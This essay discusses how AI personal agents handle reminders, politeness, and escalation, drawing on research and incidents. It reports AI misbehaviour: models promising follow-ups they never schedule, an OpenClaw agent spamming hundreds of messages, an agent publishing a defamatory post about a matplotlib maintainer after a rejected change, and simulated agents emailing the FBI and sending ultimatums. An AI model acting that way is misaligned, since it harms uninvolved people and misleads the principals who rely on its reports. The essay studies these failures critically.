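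Naming that date adds pressure, but it also makes declining easier. In the model, unwilling people never answer, but in reality some would say no if it were easy. A no is nearly as useful to the organiser as a yes, because it lets her invite another speaker. "If I haven't heard by the 13th, I'll assume you can't make it" lets him decline by doing nothing, and both of them will know what his silence meant. She has to mean it, and the wording suits an invitation better than, say, a request for money he owes.

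The chance that a reminder works is also unlikely to stay at 60%. Someone who missed the first one may have changed jobs or never see anything from that address. The second reminder would then do worse than in the table, and the agent should stop sooner or try another channel. If someone is still undecided, pressing them too early might turn a possible yes into a no.

How long to wait and how many reminders to send usually depend on the relationship. An old friend will probably answer eventually and won't mind a blunt reminder, whereas a near-stranger may never answer and may resent one. Each reminder is probably more of a burden than the last, since a third implies a reproach that the first did not. Senders are poor judges of this burden. Lab Manager reports that the email urgency bias Giurge and Bohns identified caused receivers more stress than senders predicted, especially outside business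 hours.

### Why agents get the interval wrong

To follow up well, an agent has to know how much time has passed and what that means in context. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested a related skill with a dataset called TicToc. In each conversation, an agent looks something up, time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the result. The agent has to decide whether to look it up again. For example, it needs to recheck a share price after an hour, but probably not a published regulation.

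The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios and made versions of each with a short, medium and long gap before the final question. At least five people judged each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly favoured either looking again or answering directly, and tested 18 models on them. The score averages a model's success rates on the two kinds of case, so guessing earns 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, most models scored close to 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

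The timestamps mostly made models look things up more often, including when people thought it pointless. The models also did this more in longer conversations, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the models were using the number of messages as a rough measure of time. That would be a particularly bad way to measure the hydrologist's silence, because it adds no new messages to count.

Stating the length of the gap made little difference, so the difficulty goes beyond subtracting dates. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time also had little effect. Detailed examples in the prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and extra training greatly improved several small open models. TicToc measures whether a model can identify stale information, which is not quite the same as identifying an overdue reply. The models it tested are now at least a year old, and current ones may well do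 better.

Some models can learn how long to wait if they see the results of their earlier waits. In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models started simulated computing jobs that took an average of 35, 45 or 55 seconds. They chose how long to wait before checking, and after each round they were told how many checks they had made and the total time taken. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them, as the prompt had advised. GPT-5.1 was close to the right time from the start. Qwen3-next waited 60 seconds every time, which worked because no job took much longer than 55 seconds.

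An agent could learn about its principal's correspondents in the same way, by recording how long each one takes to reply. People are harder to learn about than the computing jobs in the experiment, because those jobs always finished and the agent could check on them without annoying anyone.

Agents also sometimes fail to follow up at all, even after promising to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In one set-up, the models had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote, but the prompt did not mention this. Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters promised to act later, or said they had already arranged it, in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it judged its own answers.

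Even with a scheduling tool available, every model sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool. Telling the models what the software could and could not do nearly halved the open models' failures when no suitable tool existed, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. An automatic check that caught empty promises and had the model rewrite them worked better.

These were promises to users, but the same failure would affect the hydrologist's invitation if the agent told the organiser it would try him again on Thursday, then set no timer and never did. She would think the matter was in hand until the printer called. Too little follow-up is harder to notice than too much, because recipients don't complain about reminders they never received.

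Lost records can also cause duplicate messages. If an agent restarts with no record of Monday's reminder, it may send the same one on Tuesday. To prevent this, the agent needs a log for each recipient, stored outside the model's working memory, with the date and channel of every message and any reply.

Even an agent with a perfect memory and a good sense of time will pester people if its goal is wrong. If it gets credit for each confirmed speaker and loses none for sending messages, its best strategy is to send a fourth reminder for a 4% chance of an answer, and then a fifth.

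A human assistant would get bored or embarrassed long before that, and would have to type each reminder. An agent can send another message with almost no effort. In early 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to his iMessage account. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the tool was "simply not done yet" and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risk, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*. Boyd's wife and the random contacts had not chosen to take that risk.

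The blog AI Weirdness describes a smaller case from the recipient's side. Its author, who often gets unsolicited email about AI, received six messages from one agent within a minute. Neither account says why the agent wrote so often, and neither describes reminders after an unanswered message. But they do show that little prevents a faulty agent from sending people unwanted messages. It can send hundreds before anyone notices, while a person who misjudges an interval sends one reminder too early.

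### A reminder after two workdays

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for almost exactly the organiser's task. It invites speakers to a university seminar, tracks who has answered, and proposes what to do next. It follows plain-English rules that the user can read and edit. One preset rule is to stop contacting someone who hasn't answered after three messages. Another encourages asking for more dates if a speaker offers few, on the grounds that people "will probably reply more if you beg".

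In a walkthrough of the system, Lee, a fictional PhD student, has invited a famous professor who rarely answers email. After two workdays without a reply, a rule prompts the agent to draft a short, gentle reminder. Lee approves it, and the professor later replies with a date. This invented example illustrates how the system is meant to work, so it isn't evidence that two days is the right interval. In the illustrative model, between 29% and 50% of the people reminded at that point would have been about to reply anyway. Two workdays is rather hasty for a seminar a month away, though it would be reasonable if the professor answered email as quickly as the Yahoo users did.

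Long and colleagues tested the system with ten people, who each scheduled a simulated seminar on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, participants' comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8, while their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, just above the midpoint. The gains were modest for follow-up emails. Participants were least willing to hand over emails asking a speaker to clarify something, because these required judgement that the rules did not cover.

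Two organisers then used it to invite 27 speakers to three real events, approving every action themselves. One changed how often it followed up, its tone and its formality, and concluded that "real life is super complex". Both said it fitted their work well. However, this feedback came from the organisers, and the speakers are better placed to say whether the reminders were welcome.

Written rules have a clear advantage over habits built into a model, because a user who thinks two days is too soon to follow up can change the wait to five. But the agent also has to pick the right rule at the right time. In a test on 30 situations from the user study, the best method of choosing rules scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen rules. The system was better at detecting when a speaker's message fell outside the rules and needed the user's attention, with 93%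 accuracy on 100 cases.

### Legal limits on repeated contact

The law rarely limits how often one person may contact another, but it does so for some relationships in which one side has a strong motive to persist. In the United States, Regulation F presumes that a debt collector is harassing someone if it calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of a conversation about it. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed not to be harassing them.

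Either side can rebut the presumption. A collector might have had an urgent reason for an eighth call, and a debtor can argue that even a few calls were harassment, for instance because they came in rapid succession or after a request to stop. The numerical limit covers only phone calls, but collectors who send emails or text messages must offer a simple way to opt out.

The law on commercial email also leaves it to the recipient to decide when the messages should stop. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, an American company can send as many marketing emails as it likes until the recipient opts out, and then has ten business days to stop.

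Neither law would normally apply to an invitation to speak about river flooding, and the unstated norm is far stricter than both. An organiser who phoned a speaker seven times in a week would have a bad reputation by the end of it. An agent that treated legal limits as a guide to good manners would be unbearable to deal with, because those limits mark the point at which the state will intervene.

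The right to opt out is still worth borrowing, because the hydrologist has no easy way to stop the reminders without refusing someone he has met. An unsubscribe link would make the invitation look like advertising, but a sentence saying that a one-word no is fine would serve much the same purpose. The agent should then treat a no as final, without asking for a reason or suggesting another date.

### Would a fixed cap be enough?

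The simplest remedy for pestering is a fixed cap, such as one message and two reminders. Ordinary software can count messages and block the next one regardless of the language model's output, so a cap works even if the model can't track time. A cap per recipient would have reduced Boyd's flood of messages to a few per person. Any agent that can send messages without approval should have a cap.

A cap on the number of messages doesn't control their timing, however. The agent that sent "Third request" on Wednesday had written exactly three times. The cap therefore also needs a minimum interval between messages, measured in the recipient's working days.

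No single limit on reminders suits every message. A pharmacy warning a patient about a contaminated medicine should not give up after two reminders, while an agent asking a stranger for a favour should probably stop after one. The fixed wait of 60 seconds in *Learning to Wait* succeeded only because all the jobs were of similar length, and a personal agent's messages are far more varied.

It is also unclear what the software should count. If the organiser has one agent for the programme, another for hotels and a third for slides, each could send the hydrologist a message and two reminders, and he would get nine emails from what he regards as one person. Regulation F has the same weakness, because it counts calls separately for each debt. Counting by recipient across all of a principal's agents would solve this, but it would not limit other people's agents. Five organisers who each keep to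 a cap of three could still send him 15 messages.

This could get worse as more people use agents. In a study of Yahoo email, Kooti and colleagues found that people answer a smaller share of their messages on days when they receive more. If reminders add to the load, they may reduce the share that get an answer, which would prompt more reminders. The study shows only a correlation, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but limiting how many reminders each sender can send wouldn't prevent it.

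A cap also applies regardless of what the recipient has said. If the hydrologist writes that he has to check with his department and will answer next week, the agent should wait until that week is over before reminding him. If he declines, it should send nothing more, even if it has two reminders left. And if the agent learns from his automatic reply that he is at sea until the 20th, a reminder on the 14th is pointless.

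The agent should usually stop before it reaches the cap on reminders. When it stops, it should tell the organiser and give her the dates of its messages so that she can judge the invitee's silence fairly. She may remember that he prefers the phone, or decide to invite somebody else. Writing to his department is a more serious step, and reaching the cap doesn't justify it.

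## Tone, formality and the shifts between them

A well-timed reminder can still offend by its wording. "Please confirm 14 May by Friday" would be fine for the caterer but curt for a hydrologist the organiser has met once. The best-known theory of politeness explains the difference with a sum that an agent could, in principle, calculate before writing.

### Face and the weight of a request

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson base their theory in *Politeness* (1987) on face, the public image that people claim for themselves and want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. An act that goes against either wish is face-threatening. A reminder goes against both, because it presses the hydrologist to do something and implies that he should have done it already.

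Brown and Levinson studied Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found the same ways of softening such acts in all three. They rank them by how much they threaten the other person. From most to least threatening, the organiser's options are roughly these:

- a bald request: "Confirm 14 May by Friday."
- positive politeness, which stresses closeness: "We'd all love to have you there on the 14th. Are you in?"
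- negative politeness, which stresses the other person's freedom: "I wondered whether you'd had a chance to think about 14 May."
- a hint, which the reader can ignore without refusing anything: "The programme goes to the printer on Friday."
- saying nothing

How far down the list she should go depends on the weight of the act:

**W = D + P + R**

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. Suppose the organiser is waiting for answers from three people. An old friend has half agreed to chair the afternoon and collect two speakers from the airport, the hydrologist hasn't replied to his invitation, and the caterer hasn't confirmed an order that she has already paid for. With invented scores from 1 to 5, the weights might be:

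| Recipient | Distance | Power over her | Size of request | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old friend | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Hydrologist | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Caterer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The reminder to the hydrologist needs the most care: "Dear Professor, I know this is a busy season for fieldwork. Might you be able to tell me whether 14 May would suit you?" The reminder to the friend could be "Are you still my chair? And, er, my taxi?" For the caterer, "Could you please confirm lunch for 60 on 14 May?" is enough.

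The friend and the caterer have the same total, so the formula gives both messages the same amount of softening. But if the agent swapped the messages, the caterer would be confused and the friend would wonder what she had done wrong. The total is a rough guide to how much care a message needs, but the kind of care depends on which of the three numbers is high, so an agent that used the formula should keep the numbers separate.

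An AI agent also can't play safe by being as courteous as possible to everyone. Leech and Larina, in their 2014 article *Politeness*, distinguish how polite a phrase is out of context from how polite it is for the occasion. "Could I possibly interrupt?" is very polite out of context, but it may sound coldly sarcastic to relatives who are monopolising the conversation.

### Politeness that nobody calculates

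The formula treats politeness as a strategy that an individual chooses to get something done without giving offence. Many scholars of Japanese and Chinese object that much of politeness involves no such choice. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, gives an example from the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto. An English speaker can say "Today is Saturday" to anyone, but a Japanese speaker has to use a verb form such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relationship with the listener. Stating the day of the week threatens nobody's face, so the formula gives it a weight near zero, yet the wrong form could still be rude. Another critic, Sachiko Ide, calls this kind of politeness discernment. The speaker recognises each person's standing and marks it as convention requires, regardless of what the speaker wants.

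Matsumoto argues that Japanese speakers have to choose a form even when there is no imposition to weigh. Brown and Levinson do allow for cultural differences. In a passage that Leech and Larina quote, they write that the application of their universal principles "differs systematically across cultures". This doesn't really answer Matsumoto, because giving the three factors different values for Japan wouldn't account for that choice.

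Several of the linguists in Dimitrova-Galaczi's review reply more convincingly that every language has both kinds of politeness, and that languages differ in how much freedom they leave the speaker. English has discernment too. "Dear Professor" doesn't soften a request, and it is needed even in an email that only says the room has changed. An agent therefore has two tasks. It has to get the expected markers right, such as the title, the greeting and the form of address, and it can often look these up. It also has to judge how much to soften the request, which is harder.

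The critics are also right that softening can backfire. English speakers often make an invitation polite by making it easy to refuse. According to Leech and Larina, an invitation that ends "please don't worry if you have other plans" can strike a Russian as insincere or even offensive, because a host who really wanted the guest would insist. The advice to tell the hydrologist that a one-word no is fine is therefore risky. A British invitee would probably be relieved, but a Russian one might conclude that the organiser doesn't much want him. Leech and Larina support this with examples rather than a survey, and they warn against generalising about cultures. An agent would do better to look at how the hydrologist words his own invitations, if the mailbox contains any.

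### How correspondents change register

In the formula, distance and power are fixed before anyone writes, but in real correspondence people change the distance by how they write. The linguist Bruce Fraser, whose work Dimitrova-Galaczi also reviews, describes politeness as keeping to a contract that the parties can revise as they go. This describes an email thread well, though it is rather vague as a theory.

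Suppose the hydrologist accepts. The organiser's first message opened "Dear Professor". He answers in two lines, uses her first name and signs with his own, which is an offer to drop the titles. She does the same, and after a few more messages the greetings disappear. Then they disagree about his travel costs. His next email opens "Dear Dr", runs to four paragraphs and refers to "my message of 3 April". He has withdrawn the earlier familiarity without using a hostile word, and he may be writing for a third person who will read the thread later.

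Linguists call the way people adjust to each other's style accommodation. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) reviews some evidence for it in email. When experimenters added or removed greetings and sign-offs, people often did the same in their replies. But people don't have equal freedom to set the style. In another study the paper reviews, readers found emails without a greeting disrespectful when they came from a subordinate. If a professor leaves out the greeting, probably because he is busy, a student who does the same in reply risks seeming disrespectful.

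An agent can misread these shifts in either direction. If it takes its style from the first message in the thread, it will keep writing "Dear Professor" after the hydrologist has signed with his first name. It will look to him as though the organiser has turned down his friendly offer of first-name terms. The agent could prevent this by checking his latest sign-off before each message.

Becoming familiar too soon is probably worse, because it is awkward to go back to a title after using a first name. A model might read his two-line reply as friendly when he was only typing on a phone. Brevity is poor evidence that someone wants to be less formal, especially someone senior. A first name that he typed himself is good evidence, but the block of titles below it is weak evidence either way, since his email program adds it to every message. The agent can also be too familiar if it has stored the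 organiser's jokey style with friends and uses it in a formal letter.

Once a dispute begins, simply mirroring the other person's tone makes things worse, because each stiff message gives the other side a reason to be colder. An agent that misses the shift and answers his complaint with "No worries at all!" will annoy him more. The agent should match his form of address, deal with the complaint before anything else, and tell the organiser it acts for that his tone has changed. She may not have noticed, particularly if she reads only the agent's summaries.

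### The third reminder

Tone is hardest to get right when someone has already ignored two messages. A third is a heavier imposition than the first, so the formula calls for more softening, but by now extra courtesy may sound sarcastic. Without softening, the message becomes a threat, such as "Failure to respond by Friday will result in the withdrawal of your invitation". People usually resort to cheerfulness instead, as in "Just popping this back to the top of your inbox!" This is positive politeness, and it implies a closeness that the recipient's silence has put in doubt.

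A kindly worded message that gives a date after which silence will count as a no works better. "The programme goes to the printer on Friday, so I'll offer the slot to someone else then unless I hear from you. I'd still be very glad to have you." The consequence is the same as in the threat, but the message describes the organiser's plans rather than a penalty for the hydrologist.

### How models handle politeness

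Software suggested overly cheerful replies well before language models wrote whole emails. Robertson and colleagues cite a small study of Google's messaging app Allo, in which 43.8% of the suggested replies were positive and 3.95% negative. The 15 technology workers they interviewed raised the same problem with suggested email replies, and also mentioned suggestions that clashed with the mood of a message.

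*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison between more recent models and people. In its scenarios, someone has just done something, such as give a presentation, and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's true opinion ranges from zero to three hearts, and the speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, or has no stated goal. The researchers collected 624 answers from 156 people and as many from three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Another 156 people compared human and model answers to the same scenario and preferred the model's in 66% of trials.

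The models' style still differed slightly from people's. They chose more formal words, such as "excellent" where people wrote "great". When the speaker had liked the performance, people mostly didn't hedge, but the models hedged more. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will hear hedged praise as faint praise. In a separate multiple-choice test, models sometimes softened bad news even when the stated goal was to be accurate.

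The difference in strategies was small, though, and the raters didn't mind it. But the raters were outsiders comparing two short answers, and the researchers suspect they often picked the one that sounded nicer. A friend would compare the message with how the organiser normally writes, so "excellent" and a hedge might be enough to make her sound odd. The experiment tested feedback in a spoken style, not email, and used models from 2024.

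Models can be too direct as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that frontier models scored over 40% below native speakers on situations that call for taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals, because they defaulted to Western directness. The same model may hedge too much for an American praising a friend and still be far too blunt for an Iranian declining a gift.

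### Writing to superiors and subordinates

The hearer's power (P) should affect how an agent writes, and it may also affect what the agent agrees to. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) cast AI agents in 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as manager and employee or head chef and sous chef, and had them talk for up to 15 turns. They tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

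In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members do. Four of the six models showed the same pattern. With GPT-5, the differences were small enough that few readers would notice them. "We" and similar words made up 3.71% of the superior's words and 3.15% of the subordinate's, while "I" and similar words made up 0.77% of the superior's and 1.15% of the subordinate's.

The researchers also looked for accommodation by counting how many of eight types of word, such as articles and prepositions, each agent used at a rate closer to the other role's usual rate than to its own. The four open models adapted on six or seven types, and the two GPT models on about four. In people, the subordinate usually adapts more. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported that the lower-ranking agents did so too, but in the paper that difference is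 not statistically significant.

Status had a more consistent effect on what the agents agreed to. In one test, an agent tried to talk its partner out of an opinion. GPT-5 agents succeeded 18.2% of the time as the superior and 15.7% as the subordinate, and the gap ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points across the six models. In another test, an agent made a request that its partner should have refused. GPT-5 agents complied with 7.4% of these requests from superiors and 5.2% from subordinates, and the gap was between 2.0 and 3.7 points for every model.

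The gaps are small, and GPT-5, which judged the outcomes, agreed with human checkers only 80–83% of the time. The gaps were also generally smaller in larger models, so they may have shrunk since. But they are all in the same direction, and an agent that handles hundreds of messages gives even a small bias many chances to matter. If the hydrologist's head of department writes to say that visiting speakers always fly business class, the organiser's agent should be no more willing to agree than if a student had written it, since anyone can put "Director" in an email signature.

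An instruction can suppress the effect, but it can also leave the agent almost impossible for anyone to persuade. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, the success rate for persuasion fell to 1.8% for superiors and 1.6% for subordinates. That would be a serious fault in an agent that has to negotiate a date. It would be safer to let status determine the greeting and how gently the agent words its message, and to give the agent fixed limits on what it may concede.

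### When recipients think an AI wrote it

People read tone as evidence about the sender, but they discount it if they know that an AI produced it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations. Some learned that the sender had written it, some that an AI had, and some that an AI might have. The rest were told nothing about AI.

Zhu and Molnar set out what a consistent reader would do in the uncertain cases. If p is the probability that an AI wrote the message, the reader's impression of the sender should be:

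**(1 − p) × impression if human + p × impression if AI**

In the experiment, readers formed much worse impressions of senders when they knew that an AI had written the email. But readers who had been told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if she had written every word, although 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even readers who had been told that an AI might be involved formed more favourable impressions than they should have. For example, if readers would rate a sender 6 out of 7 for writing a message herself and 4 for having an AI write it, a reader who thinks the two equally likely should give her 5.

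The discount applies to unfriendly messages too. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a message from a friend, with or without a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. In their first study, 119 people read either an apology or a message blaming them for a failed event, then rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way. The researchers compared the two ratings to measure how strongly the message suggested a warm or cold sender. The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In a second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies, but not after boasting or blame.

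If this holds for real correspondence, a hydrologist who suspects that an agent wrote the organiser's reminder will give her little credit if it is charming, and may partly excuse her if it is cold. This is a reason to prefer plain courtesy to elaborate warmth, and she should probably write the important thanks and apologies herself. However, both experiments used imagined messages and predate the personal agents that went on sale this autumn. Recipients may have become more suspicious since. An abrupt change of style could also reveal the agent, for instance if the organiser joked with the hydrologist over dinner and her next message begins "I hope this message finds you well."

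### A blunt principal and a recipient who expects deference

Suppose the organiser wants the retired head of a river authority to open her meeting. He addresses her as "Dr", signs with his full title, and apologises before asking for anything. She is tired of writing polite messages to eminent men, so she tells her agent, "Be blunt with him. I want a yes or a no."

If the agent took her instruction literally, it would write, "Will you open the meeting on 14 May? Yes or no by Friday." He would probably be offended by a message sent in her name. The agent could instead write that it would be most grateful if he might consider whether he could possibly see his way to opening the meeting. That would please him, but it would disobey her, make the question harder to find and give him a false idea of what she is like before they meet in May.

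The message can include the expected markers without softening the request: "Dear Sir Martin, Will you open our meeting on 14 May? I need to know by Friday, when the programme goes to the printer. Yours sincerely". The question is as blunt as she wanted, but the title and closing show deference, and the reason shows that the deadline isn't a whim.

This fails if he finds directness disrespectful even when it follows a title. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *key concept politeness* (2015) notes that Arabic speakers may be direct in English to show friendliness and come across as brusque, while English speakers who are indirect in Arabic to show respect may seem distant. If his earlier emails suggest that he would take offence, no wording can satisfy both him and the organiser. The agent should then show her the draft, warn her in a sentence that he may find it abrupt, and send what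 she decides.

The user should have the last word on the tone of her emails because she bears most of the consequences. Five reminders in a week would take up the recipient's time, whereas one abrupt email irritates him briefly and mainly damages her reputation. She may also have good reasons for being blunt, since readers expect more deference from some people than from others. Robertson and colleagues cite a study in which "Thanks!" looked less professional from a woman than from a man. An agent that quietly restored every apology she had cut would hold her to an expectation she had decided to defy. Her say over tone doesn't cover insults or threats, which do the recipient more than momentary harm.

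If she has told the agent not to bother her with drafts, it should send the version with the title, since she can still be blunter in the next message.

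## Escalation: whom to involve, and when to leave a matter alone

Escalation means raising the pressure on the person first addressed, or taking the matter beyond them to a superior, an authority or the public. An abrupt email to the hydrologist stays between him and the organiser, but an email to his head of department involves a third person, who may think less of him and won't forget the email even if the organiser later apologises.

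Suppose the hydrologist has accepted, the organiser has paid €600 for his flight, and he has now stopped answering. People who want to press such a matter usually climb a ladder like this one:

| Step | What the organiser's agent might do | Who learns of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Send a reminder | Only the hydrologist |
| Ask differently | Phone him, or put a question he can answer in a word | Only the hydrologist |
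| Copy in a colleague | Add his co-author to the thread | Someone he works with |
| Go to a superior | Write to his head of department | Someone with power over him |
| Go to an authority | Complain to the body that funds his research | Someone who can penalise him formally |
| Go public | Name him in a post online | Anyone, indefinitely |

If an organiser chases an author with a reminder or a phone call and he turns out to have been in hospital, the organiser can apologise and nobody else need know. Copying in his co-author is harder to undo, although for software it only means adding one more address. An agent might add her simply because she appeared in an earlier thread, but he would take it as a sign that the organiser now wants a witness.

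### What people expect before anyone goes higher

Most people couldn't list the conditions for escalating a matter, but they tend to object when someone lacks standing to raise it, overreacts, goes public without first trying to resolve it privately, or gives no warning. All four conditions have exceptions.

If the hydrologist hasn't answered an invitation, the organiser has no standing to contact his department, because he owes her nothing that the department could enforce. Once she has paid for his flight, she can reasonably ask the department's administrator whether he is still coming. It is less clear what standing a stranger has when they notice a danger. Suppose the agent is booking a minibus for a field trip, and the driver mentions that he will have been driving since four in the morning. A bus company's rota is normally not a customer's concern, but most people would think anyone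 is entitled to speak up when passengers could die. An agent that had learned only to keep out of other people's affairs would not raise the problem before the bus left.

Proportion means matching the step to the harm. If the university's room office has overcharged the organiser by £40 and ignored two emails, a letter to the vice-chancellor would be absurd. But if the agent checks her department's accounts and finds the same overcharge on 200 bookings, £8,000 in total, a letter to the finance director seems about right. Software is good at finding such patterns, which is useful when the pattern is real, but it can just as easily search years of someone's correspondence and assemble a grievance from trivial incidents.

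People usually raise a problem privately first because the other person may have an innocent explanation. If the treasurer of the society sponsoring the meeting has claimed for the same train ticket three times, he may just be muddled. But if he is stealing, a friendly question gives him time to alter the records. The agent should then suggest that the organiser raise the matter privately with someone who oversees him, such as the society's auditor. A public warning should come first only when people need it to protect themselves, as when a caterer's chicken has made guests ill and the firm is about to serve another lunch.

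A warning gives the other person a chance to put things right, but it can become a threat. "If I can't reach you by Friday, I'll have to ask your department about the flight" gives notice of something the organiser needs to do anyway. "Answer by Friday, or your head of department will hear how you treat people" gives notice of much the same email, but is meant to frighten the recipient. An agent should send neither message unless its principal has agreed to the step. A warning can also endanger the person who gives it. A PhD student who tells her supervisor that she is about to report him for harassment risks retaliation, so an agent acting for her should not contact him about it at all.

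### How readily people intervene, and how readily models expect them to

The best evidence here on standing is a survey by Rai and colleagues. Raters expected strangers to do nothing about bad behaviour far more often than they expected family or friends to do nothing. They could also choose confrontation, gossip, telling an authority, staying away or praise. The situations came from Reddit and form a dataset called NormReact.

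The raters judged 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. They expected strangers to disapprove most, even though they also expected them to do the least about it. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions they expected from strangers, compared with 47% of those they expected from family and close friends.

The six models that Rai and colleagues tested did not capture this restraint well. In one test, the models had to predict only whether an onlooker would penalise the offender in any way. On a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false predictions, they averaged 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for looser ones and 0.48 for strangers. They predicted far too much gossip, and the open models overestimated it by up to 66% among coworkers and acquaintances. When asked what an onlooker *should* do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation,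 while people still preferred restraint. However, the proprietary models and one open model leaned towards inaction for strangers.

Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. The raters may therefore have expected too much punishment themselves, which would make the models' error larger than it looks. But the survey covered only American raters, who often disagreed with one another.

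A model's predictions of how people will react are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, because these models had no email account to use and no grievance to act on. A model could predict that most people would gossip and still not gossip itself. Its answers about what an onlooker should do are closer to a decision, but people often approve of actions they would never take, and models may do the same. An agent that wrongly predicts that onlookers normally confront offenders may see little wrong with confronting the hydrologist, while one that wrongly predicts he will be furious at a harmless reminder may never send it. Records of what agents actually do are better evidence, and one of them became famous in February 2026.

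### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the submission. The maintainers want any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it, and they had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh later explained that writing up the task had taken longer than doing it would have, and that the effort was wasted on an agent.

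The agent responded by publishing a blog post with Shambaugh's name in the title, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. His first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is in the AI Incident Database. The agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back".

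An ordinary contributor in that position could have asked what would make the change acceptable, found someone to vouch for the code, or asked another maintainer for a second opinion. The agent was entitled to do any of these things, but not to speculate about Shambaugh's psychology. After one refusal, it went straight to the most severe form of escalation, without a private message or a warning, over a change that the maintainers later decided was not worth accepting from anyone.

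It is uncertain whether the agent thought of this by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. According to the statement, also in the AI Incident Database, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent mentioned a comment. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say", but probably meant "did not", since the sentences on either side are denials. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

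His main evidence is the timing, which he sets out on his own site, The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Software was therefore very likely running the account. The timing is weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any time.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. It also contained instructions not to be nasty or leak private information, and none to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. The file included plenty of encouragement to push back, but no guidance on whom the agent could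 confront or how far it could go.

The attack was hard to undo. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The agent apologised but left the post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had come across its post before his. The technology site Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the affair because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

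Gizmodo thought it a bit much to say that the agent had cyberbullied Shambaugh, and he wrote that he could handle a blog post. But he was unusually well prepared, since he knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a reply that day. The same post about a student applying for a first job could have done lasting damage, and an agent could have written it just as easily.

### Emails to the FBI

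Models had gone to the authorities before, though only in simulations. For *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a vending machine business over many simulated months. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged when a delivery would arrive, concluded that the business had failed, and declared it closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the model reported to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had cheated it and sent a series of ultimatums, eventually giving the supplier one second to comply.

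Those models date from 2024 and nobody received the emails, so the transcripts are mainly of historical interest. But they show how one factual error can lead an agent through every stage of escalation. Both models were wrong about what had happened, and neither checked before writing an angrier message.

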